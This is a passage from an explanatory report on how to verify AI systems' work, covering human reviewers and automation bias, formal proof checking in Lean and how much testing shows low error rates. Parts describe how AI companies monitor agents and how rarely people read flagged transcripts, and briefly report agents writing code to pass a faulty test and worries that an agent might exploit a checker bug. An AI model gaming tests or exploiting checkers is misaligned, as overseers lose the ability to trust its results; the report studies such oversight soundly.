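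The retail test included only 31 good plans, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The Llama model was also about a third as likely to reject good eight-action plans when an AI model had drafted them, although rejections still rose with length. But the researchers put the error in the last action of each faulty plan, which makes the results for long plans look better than they should. When they moved the error to the middle of an eight-action plan, one of the smaller models caught it only 24% of the time, compared with 100% when it was at the end.

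Any reviewer depends on what it can observe. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Newer models can be harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Short reviews use only slightly more tokens. Han and colleagues calculate that checking eight actions at a time rather than two would save about 246 tokens per action, roughly the length of a long paragraph. But the reviewer that checked eight at a time turned down nearly all of the good plans.

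## Can human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

A human reviewer does not share an AI system's training, so she may notice mistakes that a second model would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems already in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

In experiments, reviewers often catch fewer than half of the errors. To catch more, a reviewer of benefit claims needs time to open the file and access to information that the AI's summary leaves out, such as the original pay slips. She has to know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and have the authority to reject it without a manager marking her down for slowing the queue. She also needs a reason to keep looking for errors, since someone who has just approved 500 correct claims has little cause to expect the next one to be wrong.

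Lawyers usually have most of these things, and their reviews still fail. Language models sometimes invent court cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking them up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. A later version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives one tracker's April 2026 count of 1,345 incidents, involving 803 people who represented themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. Some of the people without lawyers may not have had access to a commercial legal database, but the attorneys and judges very likely did. We can't calculate a catch rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers removed before filing.

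### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends five minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take about 833 hours a day, which would require about 104 people working eight hours without a break. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 30 wrong decisions still get through every day.

The office needs about 12 hours of review to catch each error. If it buys a better system that gets only 0.1% of decisions wrong, the same staff will catch seven errors a day, and each will take 119 hours of review. Full review becomes harder to justify as the system improves, unless each error does a great deal of harm.

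AI developers do not try to read everything their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that people review less than 0.01% of this activity for safety. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. At that pace, an incident that set off 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review, although the company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Reviewing flags quickly may not be enough either. In one incident at OpenAI, a person began looking at a flag three minutes after it appeared, but the agent's run continued for about two and a half hours.

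Academic peer review is also struggling with volume. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, and the STOC website now lists 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, and each paper normally needs several readers. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

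The STOC committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its new rules limit each author to five submissions and make all submissions public, with the authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. They may use AI to help check a paper, but not to replace their own judgement.

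A talk is quicker to judge than a long proof, but it tests whether the authors understand their argument, and people can understand an argument and still be wrong. The committee calls the rules experiments. The cap on submissions has not kept the total within the range the committee expected.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag.

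*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

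Rare errors are especially hard to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the well-documented finding that people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. In the office with 104 reviewers, each reviewer sees about 96 decisions a day, and about one of them is wrong. With the better system, each reviewer would see a wrong decision only about once every ten working days.

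Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an exercise in which checking every line of a document takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours. A full check then saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of documents contain an error. But a reviewer who checks less because the system is usually right will also check less when it is wrong.

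Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. However, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a common type of command.

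The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting that automated check as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the result suggests that adding people as a second layer would help little. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

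### What professionals catch

Professionals may also miss an AI system's errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in those three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

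In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, looked at an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, and then answered again. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

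The cited sources strongly influenced the doctors. In 48 decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where none seemed to. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the AI selected does not have independent information, even if the sources are genuine.

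Programmers had similar trouble in an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The 36 participants used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks provided, and participants had been told in the instructions that those checks did not cover every requirement. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

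In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. An office therefore can't rely on its reviewers to identify which of their approvals are doubtful.

Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it in place. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But when they could revise their own ratings, they changed only 21% of them where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

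Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and time pressure did not change the rate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those they do at work, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the result. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate how easily conscientious professionals defer to wrong advice. They may also understate it, since study participants have fewer cases to get through than professionals do at work.

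### Are people and AI better together?

A human reviewer can make an AI system's work worse, even when the reviewer does better with the AI than alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

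Those experiments predate today's language models, but the dermatology trial fits the pattern. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help. The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors, but their final answer was wrong in 67 decisions that the AI got right.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested an AI designed to collaborate better with clinicians. In their trial of 70 clinicians, the AI compared its own assessment of a case with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% without this help and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether they or the AI assessed the case first. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it. So the AI improved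 the clinicians' scores, but the trial gave no evidence that clinicians improved on the AI working alone.

Everyone in the trials worked from the same written case, which suits a language model, so these results don't show that a hospital should remove its doctors. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient, and a caseworker can phone an employer to ask whether a pay slip is genuine. People are likely to add most when they can find out something that the AI cannot.

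### When a reviewer makes things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making it acceptable for an agency to use a flawed system on the grounds that somebody is watching it, and by letting the agency and the supplier shift responsibility for the system's errors to that person.

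Suppose an agency would normally reject a system that gets 10% of claims wrong, but approves it because it expects a reviewer to catch 90% of the errors, leaving 1% of claims wrong. If she catches 39% of the errors, as the programmers did, 6.1% of claims stay wrong. She has reduced the number of errors, but claimants would have been better off if the agency had not counted on review and had rejected the system.

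An agency may also want a reviewer for appearances. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people see rulings by machines as less fair than rulings by human judges. A person who signs every decision might therefore make a process more acceptable to the public without making it more accurate.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused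 on their mistakes, although years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Michigan says a specialist remains responsible for every food-aid decision that its AI tool reviews. That is reasonable if she has the time to investigate and the authority to disagree. If she doesn't, the state is blaming her for errors she had little chance of catching.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification and evidence. Some laws already require human oversight, but an agency can employ a reviewer without measuring which errors the reviewer catches.

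### What makes review better

One popular remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research found this reduces over-reliance. Recent trials are less encouraging. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who decided first and those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The dermatologists all decided first, and many still gave up right answers.

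Deciding first also reveals where the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the dermatology trial, exactly one of them was initially right in 219 of the 736 decisions. If a third person had settled all of those correctly, accuracy would have reached 94%. That is an upper limit, and it would require reviewing about 30% of the cases again.

*Seeded errors* are mistakes an organisation plants in the work to see whether reviewers catch them. The US airport security agency projects images of weapons onto its staff's X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples without being told the known results. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents, and say that no AI company has published one for the reviewers who work behind its monitors.

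Planting known errors among real cases lets an office measure its reviewers' catch rate and also makes errors less rare. If the office adds four cases with planted errors to a reviewer's usual 96 a day, she will see about five errors a day instead of one, and her workload will grow by about 4%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and the office must remove them before they affect anyone's benefits. Reviewers who suspect a test may try harder than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

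There is little direct evidence on how much seeding errors improves the review of AI work. The closest comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants sometimes saw the agent fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a reminder fades quickly and that an office would need to plant errors often.

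Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors, half of whom saw a notice about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The trial tested the notice and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. A green light could also be dangerous if the three models share ChatGPT's error.

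How well a system identifies its doubtful cases can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In an office with 10,000 decisions a day, that would mean 960 more reviews, a full day's work for ten reviewers.

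The time saved could go into longer reviews. The same 104 reviewers could spend 25 minutes on each of the 2,000 most doubtful decisions instead of five minutes on all 10,000. If they caught 90% of the errors in those decisions, the 2,000 would have to contain about 78% of all the errors to match the 70% caught by reviewing everything.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command, although some rejections probably reflect taste rather than errors. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

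Checking fewer documents more thoroughly does not always catch more errors, though. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer on short documents that each contained one wrong figure. It found 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure per document and all of them when it could look up nine. Nine lookups would therefore find one error if used on a single faulty document, but about three if spread over nine. Human reviewers may differ, because they often have to read a whole file before they can check anything in it. An office could test this with its own reviewers by planting errors and varying how long they spend on each case.

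## When can a result be proved correct whatever produced it?

Human and AI reviewers all miss some errors. Some tasks, though, have a *sound checker*, a procedure that accepts a result only if it meets a precise statement of what counts as right. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, and the check is the same whether an expert filled it in or a child guessed.

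With a sound checker, an unreliable producer costs more but does not lead to more wrong answers. Suppose an attempt costs g, checking it costs v, and a share s of attempts succeed. On average it takes 1/s attempts to get one success, so:

cost per accepted result = (g + v) / s

If an attempt costs $1, a check costs $0.10 and 5% of attempts succeed, each correct result costs $22. A system that charges $30 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time would cost about $33 per correct result, so the less reliable system is cheaper. But if an expert has to do the checking at $10 a time, the costs rise to $220 and about $44, and the more reliable system is much cheaper.

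The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a system may never solve some problems, however often it tries.

Soundness matters most when success is rare. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are right, about 16% of accepted answers will be wrong. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, about 91% of accepted answers will be wrong. An AI judge that misses a few errors is therefore a poor substitute for a sound checker.

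### How Lean checks a proof

The best-developed sound checkers are in mathematics. A formal proof is one that somebody, usually with a computer, has checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the steps are roughly these:

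1. **Statement.** Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language, using exact definitions. Here, "a is even" means that a = m + m for some whole number m.
2. **Proof.** A person or an AI system writes the argument: if a = m + m and b = n + n, then a + b = (m + n) + (m + n). The author can leave routine steps for Lean to fill in.
3. **Expansion.** Lean turns this into a complete proof that spells out every step, including the rearrangement of the sum.
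4. **Checking.** A small program called the kernel tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.
5. **Assumptions.** Lean can list the axioms that the proof depends on, which reveals whether the author assumed something without proving it.

People have to trust the statement, the logic, the kernel and the computer that runs the kernel, but not whoever or whatever did the second and third steps.

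The kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, both the kernel and an outdated version of a second checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI security tool had found more bugs in the kernel and that the second checker caught all of them. People had gone looking for these bugs, but they are some evidence that a second checker is worth having.

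Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most people. Hales estimated that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, the company's AI, wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of that theorem in 11 days. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory. The company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

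### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line, which implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year, and almost all of them are wrong.

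On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months.

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

- The statement was right. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it well before the proof existed, so nobody had worded it to suit the proof.
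- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false theorem.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. That precaution is sensible when an AI system has written the files. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, but that people had begun to worry that one might.

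Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, made by the same company as the proof, but separate programs checked the proof, so the result doesn't rely on Claude's judgment. Anyone can rerun those programs from his published scripts.

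On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before most of them had any idea why. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he expects digesting the proof to take some time.

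### Proving the wrong statement

A sound checker shows that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that this is the statement people care about. Xena's post gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, saying that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, but other statements are much harder to check. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

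Recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, show why the exact statement of a theorem matters. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that it can, with a Lean version. The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The official prize problem permits such a force, which appears in the equations given in Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). But the theorem leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled that question with a second proof, released in November, also with a Lean version. Someone who read in September that a computer had checked the Navier–Stokes result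 could easily have thought both questions were answered.

Checking a theorem does not show that the paper accompanying it is correct. When OpenAI published several hundred mathematics papers in October, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena's post, in around 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof, which factored x³ − x² − x + 1 incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right factors. The Lean check therefore confirmed the theorem but did not reveal the error in the original proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, where, for example, one estimate is stronger than the closest one in the Lean code.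 They claim only that the Lean code cannot show that the paper's written argument is right, not that the paper is wrong.

The same could happen in a benefits office. If a program verifies the amount a family receives and an AI system writes the letter explaining it, the amount will be right, but the letter may contain errors about how it was decided.

Translating a proof into Lean also takes time. OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to find their proof, and writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17, according to a passage quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

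### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. A program's *specification* is the exact statement of what it should do. *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that once somebody has described a program mathematically, showing that it meets its specification is a form of theorem proving. A proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed after passing all their entry tests.

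Tests are also easier to cheat than proof checkers. The agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code to satisfy a faulty test, and that tactic would not get them past a sound checker with a good specification. With a bad specification, though, a program can pass the checker without doing its job. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

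AI systems can now write verified programs that people use. An example is con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude, under "heavy supervision" from Breitner, wrote both the program and the proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel.

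Even this proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions, and it does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

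A proof checker is unusually well suited to being proved correct, because "never accept a false theorem" is a short and exact specification. A benefit calculator might be suitable too. A state could have an AI system write one, with a proof that it applies the published formula correctly to any set of household figures. The AI system would not calculate individual awards, so its error rate would not affect them.

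### Demanding guarantees of AI itself

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a framework for obtaining guarantees of this kind for AI systems themselves. The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Dalrymple has also led Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these ideas at the British funding agency ARIA.

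This approach is attractive because people could rely on the system without understanding how it works inside, much as they can rely on Alpöge's proof. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. To prove that an agent will never pay an ineligible household, somebody would have to model whether employers report wages truthfully. Mathematicians don't have this problem because their proofs don't depend on data that people can falsify.

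A deeper objection is that most decisions about people have no exact specification. Food-aid rules generally treat people who live together, and customarily buy and prepare food together, as one household, but "customarily" doesn't mean an exact number of shared meals. An office could set the threshold at ten a week, and a program could apply it perfectly, but the office would have invented a new rule that may be unfair to some flatmates. Lawmakers often choose vague words on purpose, so that officials can handle cases nobody foresaw.

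We cannot rely on AI to remove the vagueness. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity even in mathematical writing, which is far more precise than most law. Their result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it does not rule out good translations of ordinary ones. But somebody still has to judge whether each translation is faithful.

The objection still allows guarantees about parts of the process. An office could prove that its software never pays the same claim twice, or never sends a refusal without a notice of the right to appeal. Neither guarantee requires defining a household. Both would hold even if the AI system deciding claims were badly wrong, although a family could still be wrongly refused.

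### Which tasks have an exact check?

Before choosing an AI system for a task, an office can ask whether anyone could define exactly what counts as a right answer, and whether a program could test for it. If not, the office can time a competent reviewer to see whether checking an answer takes much less work than producing one.

| Type of check | Examples | Does the AI system's error rate matter? |
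|---|---|---|
| Exact | A formal proof; a benefit amount calculated from agreed figures | Only to the cost |
| Cheap but imperfect | Running tests on code; comparing a stated wage with an employer's records | Yes, because some errors get through |
| As hard as the work | Deciding whether two flatmates are one household; judging whether a claimant is telling the truth | Yes, and a thorough check means doing the work again |

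Many jobs combine these types of check. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a cited case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. A food-aid claim involves all three types, so the office can split the claim into parts and use an exact check wherever one exists. For the household question, the office will need evidence of how often the system gets such questions wrong.

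## How much testing shows that an AI system errs rarely enough?

No program can check exactly whether two flatmates count as one household, so an office that wants an AI system to decide such questions has to rely on test results. Suppose the office tests the system on 3,000 past claims whose correct outcomes it already knows, and finds no mistakes. This is evidence that the system gets at most about one claim in 1,000 wrong.

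### The rule of three

If a system gets a share p of claims wrong and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n claims right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a clean record unlikely, so we can reject any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is the value at which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

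highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If an office tests an AI system on 3,000 claims and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the system errs at most once in 1,000 claims. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that erred more often would make at least one mistake in about 95% or more of such tests. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the office cannot rule out 1,000 wrong decisions in the next million.

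Each error in the test raises the limit, to about 4.7/n with one error, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. An office that finds one error therefore needs to test about 4,700 claims, rather than 3,000, to reach the same conclusion.

Much less testing is needed when errors are common. If clerks get 5% of claims wrong, 60 claims handled without an error are enough to show that the system does better. A small improvement is harder to show. If the system's true error rate is 4%, the office would need about 2,700 claims for an 80% chance of showing that the system beats the clerks' 5%.

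An AI system could process three million test claims, which no clerk could, but someone would have to work out the right answers to score its results. At five minutes a claim, that would take one person about 140 years of full-time work.

The arithmetic also holds only if the office notices every error and the trials are independent. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, a clean record on 3,000 claims supports an upper limit of about one error in 700 claims. If the 3,000 claims are 30 variations on each of 100 families' circumstances, they may be worth as few as 100 independent trials, which would support an upper limit on the error rate of just 3%, even if reviewers caught every error.

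Testing several systems and choosing the best one raises the chance that the winner passed by luck. If ten suppliers each offer a system that errs on average once in 1,000 claims, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through 3,000 claims without a mistake. The office should therefore test the winner again on fresh claims.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

Road deaths are so rare that driverless cars need a very long test to show they are safe enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

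Waymo has a much larger fleet, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the calculation also requires that nobody died, which Waymo's summary doesn't show because it combines deaths with serious injuries. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much between places.

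Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. These are the approximate numbers implied by its published rates:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
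| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Even three crashes are now enough to support a conclusion. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as nine crashes over that distance, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark. But the count may rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious and marks a crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can download. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

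Outside researchers also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded American institute IIHS, puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. The institute counted crashes that its researchers judged serious enough for a police report. Waymo lists the institute as a research partner. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

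IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies' mileage was not available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This method cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would also have had none about one time in seven. We also can't assume that deaths have fallen as much as injuries. Injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in front-to-rear collisions, so the effect on deaths depends on which kinds of crash cause them.

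### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. This is the main reason Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by experiment.

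Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered a tester who begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. A run of t₀ hours without failure makes high rates less plausible. Averaging over the rates that remain gives:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

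After 10,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without one. To be 99.9% sure that it would run for a billion hours without failing, a tester would first need to watch it run for 999 billion hours without a failure.

Someone with other evidence, such as the developer's record on similar products, can start with more confidence in the system. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence is far too weak to justify claiming a failure rate like one in a billion. Airliners may well be that safe, but testing before use cannot show it.

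### Tests that differ from the work

A test record predicts future errors only if the test cases resemble a random sample of the work to come.

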